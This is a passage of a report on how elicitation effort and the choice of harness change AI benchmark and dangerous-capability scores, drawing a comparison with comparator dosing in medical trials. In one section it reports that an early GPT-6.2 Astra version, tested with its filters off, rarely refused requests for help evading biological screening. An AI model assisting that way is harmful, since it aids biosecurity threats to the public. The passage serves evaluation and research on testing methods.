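In the same month, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented Schema, a harness that has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. With Schema, the same model scored 95.35% on the public games.

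A reader who saw only OpenAI's rerun would have concluded that Sol played worse than the average person, even with its maker's preferred settings. With Schema, Sol scored about twice the human average.

The two efforts had different aims, which explains part of the gap. OpenAI wanted to test Sol with the settings it uses in its own products, not to find the highest possible score. The Schema team first ran Sol at a high reasoning setting, then used the maximum setting to rerun every game on which it scored below 80, and kept the better result. Anyone can study the public games, so a harness designed with them in view might do less well on games that nobody has seen. These are good reasons not to treat 95% as Sol's score on unfamiliar games in general. Even so, a score of 38% with the developer's settings does not show that a model is near its limit.

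ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous abilities, but a similar error in a test that does would be serious. If 50% had been the threshold for ruling out a dangerous ability, OpenAI's result would have supported ruling it out, and the outside team's result would have refuted that conclusion within weeks.

OpenAI's rerun also led to a dispute about unequal effort. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that its settings put Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize defended its use of one standard setup for every company's models. The two still disagreed about whether ARC Prize had run Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, the models did not get the same help even though they ran in the same harness. Readers could not have learned of that difference from the statement "all models used the same harness" alone.

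### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra, its strongest version, reached that score with the adapter for OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

After testing the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize committed to reporting both kinds of result and labeling them clearly, so the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* define the two harnesses. A reader who sees both scores can see that the adapter added almost 30 points, and can choose the score that fits the question. The table gives the figures for four models. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the results page, which does not name the harness, but the score is too far above the model's standard score to have come from the standard harness.

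| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness changes which company leads. Anthropic's model is 11 points ahead of OpenAI's newest in the standard harness and about 2 points behind it with the adapters. Someone who saw only the adapter scores would think the four models were nearly equal, while someone who saw only the standard scores would think Gemini 4 Argon was far behind. Gemini 4 Argon needs only a different way of keeping its earlier work to come close to the others.

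The adapter also obscures most of the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 0.1 points with the adapter and 7.6 with the standard harness. The easier format of the virology test may have obscured o3's improvement over o1 in the same way. The setup that brings out the most ability can be poor for comparing strong models, because they all score close to the maximum. A tester who wants to measure both a model's capability and its improvement may therefore need two setups.

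ARC Prize's results page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It lists GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard harness, below GPT-6.2's 100.00%, from the adapter, so readers could make the same unequal comparison that spread after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. A label on the leaderboard does not help people who see only the summary table or a news story based on it. Naming the harness next to each score would fix this.

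### How often findings change

Cases like these show that a weak or poorly explained setup can mislead readers, sometimes badly. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because surprising reruns are much more likely to become public. Google would have had little to report if Naptime had left GPT-4 Turbo's score at 0.05. Suppose 100 teams rerun published tests with more effort, and only the five that find an important change publish their results. Readers would see a changed finding in every published rerun, although the true rate was 5%.

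Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction, because outsiders can repeat a test with one thing changed only if they know how the first testers ran it. Google had Meta's prompt, and OpenAI could inspect ARC Prize's harness. The omissions in Anthropic's tests are known because Anthropic disclosed them. Similar omissions at a less forthcoming company might never become public, so cases in which the developer didn't report its elicitation effort are probably underrepresented among the known ones. Nobody can say which of the two selection effects is larger.

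A better estimate would need a random sample of published low scores. Researchers would rerun every test with the same additional effort, such as ten attempts, a larger token budget and a modern scaffold, and publish all the results. If 10 of 40 reruns crossed the developer's own threshold, the estimated rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 40%. That would be precise enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one. However, the sample could include only tests the researchers could repeat, so it would leave out the least transparent reports unless their developers agreed to help.

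## How much published reports disclose

Outsiders need to know how the original testers ran a test before they can judge what a low score means or rerun the test with more effort. Researchers have measured how often developers' model reports, public databases of scores and academic papers include this information, and found large gaps in all three.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues. Their audit covered all the chemical and biological benchmark results in the reports, including o3's virology scores. It left out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps human participants, because STREAM does not yet cover them.

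STREAM has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, such as one set for human marking and another for marking by a model, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The raters judged each criterion satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Partial credit required every detail on a minimum list, and full credit also required all or most of a longer list. If a company said it had withheld a detail because it was sensitive, the raters accepted an outside party's assurance instead.

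For the OpenAI and Anthropic reports, two of the three researchers rated each test independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first rating of the Gemini report because time was short, but all three discussed it afterwards. They sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

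Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and 8 were fully met by at least one. The reporting on individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-answer questions on biological risk. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23, and none in Google DeepMind's met more than 5 of 19.

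Each company could therefore improve its reports a good deal by copying the others. For the virology test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it compared its model only with earlier Gemini models, while both competitors gave human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison had the format mismatch described earlier.

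No report even partly met the other seven criteria. One required a sufficiently detailed description of elicitation. Companies often gave some basic information, but never enough for partial credit. Another required a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. A reader needs both to check a rule-out claim against the inequality S(e) + G < T, because the elicitation details help to estimate G and the results that would have changed the conclusion help to fix T. Anthropic did publish thresholds for its individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

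The companies also gave no example questions. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, including specific steps of the "weaponization pathway". Readers can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, so they can't guess whether a search tool or a larger token budget would have raised the score.

The audit probably gives too favourable a picture of the industry in 2025, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open about these tests. Some competitors had published no report for their best models, or too little to compare. On the other hand, all three raters had helped write STREAM, and companies could not have followed it because it came out after their reports. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings.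 Their overall impression was that model reports had become more detailed over time.

### Examples from newer reports

Some newer documents indicate later reporting practice, but they are far too few to count as an audit. A fairly full account of elicitation effort would cover the prompt, tools, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts, fine-tuning and staff time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess its "High" and "Critical" danger levels from those that were only informative, which helps readers see which low scores matter most. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places the biology section on pages 7 to 22 and quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several tests.

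One of them is Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which the model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The description Turner quotes makes the content of the prompt fairly clear but does not cover the other six items, which a reader would have to look for elsewhere in the card. Web access could still matter because the model might have found closely related experiments, even though it could not have looked up the results themselves.

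SecureBio, an outside tester, disclosed more about safeguards and timing in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested one version of the model with the separate biological filters switched off, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full protection that the public would get. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. It therefore had 18 days in all, and only a week with the updated versions.

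SecureBio tested Astra on a set of requests for help with evading biological screening. With the filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. A report that named the model but not the version could have accurately given either result.

Anthropic also reported which safeguards were in place in some of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. It used a helpful-only variant to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. It tested the model's behaviour as an agent in Claude Code, without the extra safeguards that protect the public product.

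The summary of the same report presents the cyber results as comparisons, with Opus 5.5 matching or beating Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every test reported. Anthropic had likewise emphasised that Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Even rankings of one company's models are hard to interpret unless all the models had similar budgets and scaffolds.

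Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which applies the company's Frontier Safety Framework to a model from late 2025, defines cyber risk by how far the model could lower the cost of a serious attack "if integrated into an AI system". The scaffold is therefore especially important, because a test without a realistic one would not measure this risk. To estimate the attacker's costs, a reader would also need the token budget and the number of attempts.

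Companies can also publish their methods without describing elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' tests for dangerous capabilities. For one developer's cyber tests, it lists the test environment, the elicitation setup (such as the ability to run Bash and Python) and baseline scores. For another's, it lists threat modelling and how the developer built the challenges. Both are useful, but only the first helps a reader estimate the elicitation gap.

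### Databases of test results

Many people get scores from leaderboards and comparison sites instead of model reports. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined such records in a database covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. They checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to repeat it.

For an ordinary benchmark, the required items were the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, and the maximum number of tokens it could write. For a test of agents, they also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation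 plan and the run limits were always missing.

These figures describe the database, and the original publications may contain more. Much of the data came from automatic converters and copies of leaderboards, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field can be empty because nobody captured the information. The figure of 100% for agent benchmarks suggests that this happened fairly often, since some testers do publish their limits, as AISI does for its cyber tests. Someone who consults only the leaderboard lacks the information either way, but the cause matters for judging how open the testers were.

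The same doubt applies to the comparison between developers and outsiders. The database contained results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap is worse when developers report on their own models. That may well be true, but the database has converters for three common evaluation programs that record settings as they run. If outside testers use these programs more often, and developers publish their scores in PDFs and blog posts, some of the difference comes from the format of the published results.

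In another respect, the survey overstates disclosure. It counted an ordinary benchmark result as complete if the testers reported a temperature and a token limit, even if they said nothing about tools, fine-tuning or how many attempts they made. So the remaining 3.5% of results may not have included a full account of elicitation effort.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models and practices. Its average score has fallen from 58 to 40, according to the 2026 AI Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite. The average could have fallen because the same companies disclosed less, because less open companies joined the list, or because the questions became harder. The index also covers much more than testing. The drop is therefore weak evidence about elicitation, and it is compatible with Reed and colleagues' impression that reports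 on danger tests have become more detailed.

### Academic papers

The largest audit is *Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor revised in September 2026. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested a named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 qualified. The study focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and grouped the remaining papers separately.

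DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a language model, extracted information from every title and abstract. The researchers also had machine-readable full texts for 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the total, and the model searched these for details of the test. The table shows how often it found those details.

| Detail | Share of full texts that stated it, where it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
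| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every applicable part of the setup | 1.18% |

The last row represents 36 of 3,052 papers. The figure is low partly because a paper fails if it omits even one item. If each paper had four items to state and a 50% chance of stating each, independently, only 6% of papers would state all four. For models that can use tools, the combined rate can hardly exceed 5.6%, the share of papers that mention tool use. The separate rates therefore give a better picture of what readers are missing.

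Complete disclosure rose from 0.60% of papers in 2023 to 0.95% in 2024, 1.20% in 2025 and 3.00% in early 2026. These figures understate the improvement because newer models have more settings to report. The first reasoning settings, for example, arrived with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. But only 36 papers over the four years disclosed everything, so each yearly rate depends on a small number of papers.

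The share of papers that disclosed everything also varied by field. It was 2.42% in coding, 2.16% in scientific reasoning and 1.28% in medicine. None of the 705 papers on education or the 84 on law disclosed everything, though the law sample is so small that its true rate could still be above 4%.

Many papers didn't identify the model they tested. The study classed the most capable model tested as GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others said only "ChatGPT", which the researchers assumed meant a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. By 2025, the name could have referred to several much stronger models, so readers of these papers don't know which model produced the score, let alone how hard the testers tried.

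Abstracts disclose even less about the setup. Of 1,044 abstracts of papers on models that can reason, only 23 (2.2%) stated whether reasoning was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts in the study (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23% a year, which would take a share of 50% to 55% in one year. As in the hypothetical study of clinical diagnosis described earlier, a general conclusion doesn't show readers that the result depends on one model and its setup.

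### Medical papers in leading journals

Ko and colleagues (2025) used the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist to audit 159 medical papers on language models, published in the top tenth of journals between November 2022 and June 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor report that 96.9% of the papers named the model version, but only 50.9% gave the test date and 49.1% the exact prompt. The randomness of the model's answers was covered in 15.1%, and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access.

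The test date is the only item that both audits measured. Ko and colleagues found it in 50.9% of papers, while *Frontier Lag* found it in 18.4% of full texts and 28% of those on medicine. Much of this gap is probably because *Frontier Lag* also includes preprints and less selective journals.

Prompting strategy is the best-reported part of the setup in *Frontier Lag*, at 71.9%, but many of the papers that report it probably still don't contain enough to reproduce their prompts. A paper can meet that item by stating that it used a "zero-shot" prompt, meaning one without worked examples. Another researcher would need the exact words to repeat the test, and Ko and colleagues found that fewer than half of the papers in leading journals provided them.

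Papers in better journals don't seem much more likely to disclose whether the model had tools. In Ko and colleagues' audit, 6.3% of papers mentioned web access, close to the 5.6% in *Frontier Lag* that mentioned tool use, although the two items are not identical. The omission may be innocent, since researchers may not think to mention a feature they didn't use, but readers still can't tell whether a model failed with a search engine or without one.

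### How reliable the *Frontier Lag* figures are

Using a language model to read the papers is a weakness, because any statement the model missed was recorded as missing from the paper. The researchers had planned to use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini but switched to DeepSeek's model, partly because it cost about 7% as much. On the most important questions of judgement, its answers agreed reasonably well with those of one of Anthropic's Opus models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.65 on each of these questions.

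Gringras and Salahshoor also independently coded a sample themselves. Gringras used a language model to help settle their disagreements, so this check was not entirely human. In the resulting set of 231 papers, 53.2% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, close to the 52.5% estimated for the whole collection.

Whether a paper mentions tools is a simpler question, and language models tend to answer such questions well. In a later study by Ko and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1 were between 85.9% and 100% accurate on the factual items of the medical checklist. If DeepSeek's model missed one in five statements about tool use, the true rate would be 7% instead of 5.6%, which is still very low. Errors matter more for the 1.18% of papers with complete disclosure, because a few mistakes in either direction would noticeably change a count of 36 papers.

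The researchers also lacked the full text of three quarters of the papers. Those papers may differ from the rest, but only a large difference would change the overall result. For 20% of all the papers to state tool use, about 25% of the missing ones would have to state it, more than four times the rate in the papers the researchers could read. A more likely problem is that some authors put their settings in a supplementary file or a code repository. The audit would probably have counted those settings as undisclosed if the PDF didn't include them.

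Another headline figure, the lag behind the best models, is much less reliable. The researchers measured it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. They compared the best model in each paper with the best model publicly available on the date of the test. The median lag was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points below Claude Opus 4.5.

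Most papers didn't give a test date, so the researchers usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming a one-year delay instead lowers the median lag to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the lag was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Authors who record the date may also be more careful to use recent models, so the assumption may not account for the whole difference.

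The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The median lag was above zero and grew over time under every assumption the researchers tried. In their main analysis, it grew by about 4 points a year. But a paper can test an old model and still describe its setup fully, so the lag does not measure undisclosed elicitation effort.

The researchers also counted papers that did three things: tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, used weak elicitation or left part of it undisclosed, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without a human comparison. In fields where the researchers expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers did all three. The share rose to 36.8% when they counted either a general conclusion or a missing comparison as enough for the third. Both figures are correct under their definitions, so neither should be cited as the rate of misleading papers.

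Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers reporting failures tested weaker models than papers reporting successes. Models in papers with negative conclusions trailed the best models by 0.29 points less than models in other papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points less to 0.20 points more. This suggests that outdated models are a problem in optimistic papers as well as pessimistic ones. The analysis covered only the choice of model, so low effort with tools or prompts could still have caused many of the failures.

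### An illustration that mixes models and setups

To show how omissions could compound, Gringras and Salahshoor started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. They imagined nine downgrades, such as turning off reasoning or removing tools, and multiplied the share of performance that each would leave. The product was about 12%, which would reduce the score to 9.9%. Even nine downgrades that each preserved 90% of performance would together leave only 39% of it.

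The example is far too weak to estimate the elicitation gap, and the researchers offer it only as an illustration. They based three of the nine steps on direct comparisons and estimated the other six from the nearest public results. The model also changed in at least four steps. For example, they compared Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4 for the step labelled as turning off reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the scaffold step, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o for the tools step.

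Those three steps and a fourth, a move to a lower tier of model, keep 90%, 53%, 69% and 88% of the performance, respectively. Multiplied together, they reduce the score from 80.8% to about 23%, so most of the fall comes from steps in which the model also changed. The scaffold step's 47% loss is also much larger than the differences Liu and Han found with the model held fixed, which were mostly within about 5 percentage points.

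Multiplication is also a simplification, because it assumes that each step removes the same share of performance whatever else has changed. The researchers point out that one part of a setup can make up for another. For example, extra tokens can replace some of the benefit of a scaffold. If so, the combined loss would be smaller than the calculated loss.

### Missing details and wrong results

All of these audits measure disclosure, and none tests whether better elicitation would have changed a result. Gringras and Salahshoor, who did not rerun any of the 18,574 evaluations, write that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A team that worked hard on prompts and tools but described them in one vague sentence would rate lower in such an audit than a team that carefully documented a single attempt without tools, even though the first team's result might be much closer to the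 model's limit.

The audits also count each missing detail as one item, although the same omission matters more in some tests than in others. In AISI's study, HealthBench scores stopped rising within the usual token budget, so a paper that omitted the token limit would probably not mislead readers much. In a long hacking test, the limit could determine whether the model succeeds or fails, so omitting it could mislead readers far more.

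The data from Reuel and colleagues come closest to connecting missing setups with changed results. Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database had results from more than one party. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks, so outside checks were scarcer for agents, where the setup can matter a great deal. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5%.

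Different setups probably caused many of these disagreements, but the threshold doesn't account for chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs with the same setup will differ by more than five points over 40% of the time. Chance usually has a smaller effect than this because real models answer many questions the same way every time. Separating the effects of chance and setup would require the settings and the number of runs behind each score, but the organisations' entries rarely include even the settings.

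## What medicine learned from requiring trials to report dose and protocol

Medicine faced the same problem decades earlier. A clinical trial's result depends on how much of a treatment patients received, for how long and from whom, and trial reports have often left these facts out. Journals and governments have since tried to make researchers state them, with mixed success.

### What a trial has to state, and who requires it

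Researchers write a trial's protocol, or plan, before they enrol patients, and a report once they have results. Each document has its own reporting standard.

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a guideline for reporting randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), is a checklist of 30 items. Researchers should describe the treatment and the comparator (whatever the other patients receive, such as a rival drug) in enough detail for someone else to repeat the trial. A new item covers how staff actually gave both treatments, which may differ from the plan. Researchers should also say where to find the protocol and list any important changes made to the trial after it began.

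SPIRIT is the matching standard for trial protocols. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that funders, ethics committees, regulators and journals rely on protocols. A public protocol also makes it harder for researchers to quietly change a trial's main outcome after seeing the data.

TIDieR is a shorter checklist for describing the treatment itself. It suits most kinds of treatment, including drugs. *Assessing the reporting quality of physical activity programs in randomized controlled trials* lists TIDieR's 12 items, which include the materials, the procedure, the provider, the dose, and any tailoring to individual patients.

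All three are professional norms. A journal that endorses CONSORT can reject a paper that ignores it, but the researchers have broken no law. Legal duties are narrower. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) and its later regulations require the organisation responsible for a trial to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the organisation must also post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, which is when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome.

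The law covers only certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the website listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and that the law did not cover most of them. The exempt studies include earliest-phase drug trials and all trials of behavioural treatments.

Registration does not guarantee a good description of the treatment either. *Inadequate description of educational interventions in ongoing randomized controlled trials* examined a random sample of 150 registered trials of educational programmes, and 59% of the entries did not describe the programme adequately.

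### Rival drugs at unsuitable doses

The closest medical parallel to unequal elicitation is a trial that compares a new drug with an unsuitable dose of an older one. The older drug may work poorly if the dose is too low or cause unnecessary side effects if it is too high, and either error makes the new drug look better.

Companies testing a newer generation of schizophrenia drugs often compared them with haloperidol, an older antipsychotic. The newer drugs caused fewer movement problems, such as tremor and stiffness, and seemed to do more for "negative" symptoms, such as social withdrawal. Hugenholtz, Heerdink and colleagues (2006), in *Haloperidol Dose When Used as Active Comparator in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked whether the comparison had been fair. They collected 51 trials published before 2005, of which 49 gave the average dose that patients actually took, and compared these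 doses with official recommendations.

| Official recommendation | Upper limit per day | Trials with a higher average dose |
|---|---|---|
| US, moderate illness | 6 mg | 46 of 49 (94%) |
| UK, initial treatment | 9 mg | 39 of 49 (80%) |
| US and UK, severe illness | 15 mg | 17 of 49 (35%) |

The trials had strict entry rules and included few patients with the severe illness that could have justified some of the high doses. The average dose fell from 18.8 mg in the trials of 1988 to 1994 to 11.5 mg in those of 2000 to 2004, which was still nearly twice the US limit for moderate illness.

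High doses of haloperidol cause more movement problems, which can look like negative symptoms. Hugenholtz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 52 trials which found that, after accounting for dose, newer antipsychotics were no more effective and no better tolerated overall, and caused only modestly fewer movement problems.

Leucht, Kissling and Davis (2009) dispute part of this in *Second-generation antipsychotics for schizophrenia*. They point out that later, larger meta-analyses did not find that high doses of haloperidol explained the newer drugs' greater effectiveness. In their own analysis of 150 double-blind trials, four of nine newer drugs worked better than the older ones. Most of the nine also caused fewer movement problems than haloperidol did at doses below 7.5 mg. Two of the three had received fees from companies that make such drugs.

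*Positive and Negative Symptoms Changes in Schizophrenia Patients on Antipsychotic Treatment*, a more recent analysis, gives the critics some support. It found that in dose-finding trials, haloperidol worked best at about 6 to 7.5 mg a day and less well above that. The high doses therefore probably exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage in side effects, but it is less clear how much they distorted the comparison of effectiveness.

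Both sides could argue from the same figures because the trials had reported their doses. Hugenholtz and colleagues excluded only two trials for lack of dosing information. Reporting doses let outsiders notice unsuitable ones and estimate their effect, though it did not stop researchers from choosing them.

The opposite error, too low a dose, may have affected clozapine's trial results. Clozapine clearly beat older antipsychotics in important early trials, at average doses of 523 and 600 mg a day. In later trials it showed little advantage over other newer drugs, but its doses were usually well below 400 mg, and below 210 mg in five trials. Leucht and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison still needs a trial with enough clozapine. Comparing another drug with low-dose clozapine is much like comparing a new AI model with a rival that had one attempt per task and no tools.

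The ASCENT cancer trial shows why readers may need the protocol as well as the paper. *Sacituzumab govitecan in metastatic triple negative breast cancer (TNBC)* criticises the trial's rules for patients who developed a fever with a severe shortage of white blood cells. After the first such episode, the protocol required doctors to keep patients on the new drug at the same dose and give them a treatment that restores white blood cells. Patients on standard chemotherapy had their dose lowered, and the protocol did not require the supportive treatment. The published paper gave rules for the new drug that differed from the protocol's, so readers of the paper alone could not have seen the inequality.

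Comparators do not always get worse treatment, however. *Duration of treatment in oncology clinical trials* looked at 23 instances in which an approved cancer drug later served as the comparator for a newer one. Patients took the drug for a shorter time as a comparator in 11 of the 23, about as many as expected if the role made no difference. Shortening treatment is only one way to weaken a comparator, and patients may also stop a drug early for medical reasons.

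Wording can favour a sponsor even when the doses are fair, and a rule about reporting the dose does not address this. Leucht and colleagues had earlier rated the abstracts of 33 company-funded comparisons between newer antipsychotics, and 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. Yet company-funded trials did not find larger effects than independent ones, so the researchers attribute most of the pattern to spin.

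### Whether the rules changed what researchers report

Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete trial reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, which combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in other journals. This does not prove that CONSORT caused the difference, because endorsing journals may also attract more careful researchers and have stricter editors.

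Comparisons over time give a more mixed picture. The table below shows three studies, with the number of trials in brackets.

| Kind of trial | What the study measured | Earlier trials | Later trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes to help patients keep to their treatment | Key facts about the treatment, out of 8 | 5.71 (42) | 5.87 (134) |
| Preparation for surgery | Agreement with TIDieR | 64% (13) | 62% (56) |
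| Preparation for surgery | Agreement with CONSORT | 60% (13) | 74% (56) |
| Drugs for psychiatric and neurological illness | Trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov | 10% (101) | 100% (41) |

The first row comes from *Description of complex interventions* (Candy, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2018), which compared trials from 2002–2007 with trials from 2010–2015, before and after a 2008 extension of CONSORT for treatments other than drugs. The small rise in that row was not statistically significant. Reporting improved for some items, such as whether a manual or protocol existed, which rose from 29% to 56%. It got worse for others, and 34% of the later trials still did not describe what the comparison group received. The study included only trials that gave more than one sentence to the treatment's content, so descriptions in general were probably poorer.

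The trials of preparation for surgery are a more direct test of TIDieR, which appeared in 2014. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in prehabilitation* compared trials from 2004–2013 with trials from 2014–2022. With only 13 trials in the earlier group, a rough 95% interval for the change in TIDieR agreement runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 8, so a modest benefit is possible. Agreement with CONSORT rose by 14 points over the same period, which is hard to attribute to chance. Researchers seem to have become better at describing how they ran their trials but not at describing the treatment.

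One likely reason is that few journals asked them to. Of the 112 journals in Candy and colleagues' sample, 52 required CONSORT in 2017 and one recommended TIDieR. Trials in journals with a reporting requirement scored 0.24 points higher out of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also understate the effect of these policies, because some journals adopted them only after publishing the trials.

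Reports of drug and device trials can have large gaps too. *Completeness of intervention description in invasive cardiology trials* found that published papers reported a median of 6.5 of the 12 items on the TIDieR checklist. More than 90% of the papers omitted how long the treatment lasted, whether doctors tailored it to the patient and whether they modified it during the trial.

The last row of the table shows the biggest change. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind drugs that US regulators approved between 2005 and 2014. Only 10% of the trials not covered by FDAAA had posted results, compared with all of the covered trials. Before FDAAA, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result were unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, this was true of one of six such trials, but six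 are too few to rule out chance.

These figures probably come from a setting where the law works best, because a company seeking approval for a drug has much to lose by annoying the regulator. Norms were also changing. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics, added trial registration in 2008 and the reporting of results in 2013.

Compliance appears much lower where no legal duty applies. In October 2020, thirty leading UK universities had not posted summary results for 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, about 90% of those due. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted only four trials that the US law covered, but the true number was probably higher because a court ruling that year had extended the law to older trials. Only 1.6% of the trials met the World Health Organization's best practice. Universities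 also differ from drug companies in staff and money, so the legal duty may not explain all of the difference in compliance.

Estimates of compliance depend heavily on which trials one counts. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* found results online for only 73 of 243 trials (30%), but that is not a compliance rate because the law did not apply to all of them.

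Enforcement has been slow. The US Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Posted results can also disagree with published ones. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the large late-stage trials it examined from leading journals. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but readers could not have found any of them without the posted results.

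On this evidence, the most effective rule was narrow, could be checked by an official, and applied when companies needed something from the regulator. Voluntary requests for a full description of the treatment achieved much less. The studies cover different kinds of trial, so the comparison between the law and voluntary requests is only suggestive.

### How reviewers treat missing information

Even with these rules, reviewers of medical evidence regularly find reports that omit something important. They have to judge each trial's risk of bias, which is how likely its design or reporting is to have skewed the result.

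Cochrane's original tool had reviewers rate the risk from several possible sources of bias as "low", "high" or "unclear". One source was staff foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get, since they might then steer healthier patients towards the new drug. If the report did not explain how the researchers had prevented this, reviewers normally chose "unclear". They also chose it when they knew the facts but could not tell whether those facts mattered.

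RoB 2, which replaced the tool in 2019, drops the "unclear" rating and uses "low risk", "some concerns" and "high risk". Reviewers reach a rating by answering specific questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". If a report omits how staff concealed the next assignment, the rating is usually "some concerns". It becomes "high risk" if the groups also differed at the start in a way that suggests a problem with the randomisation.

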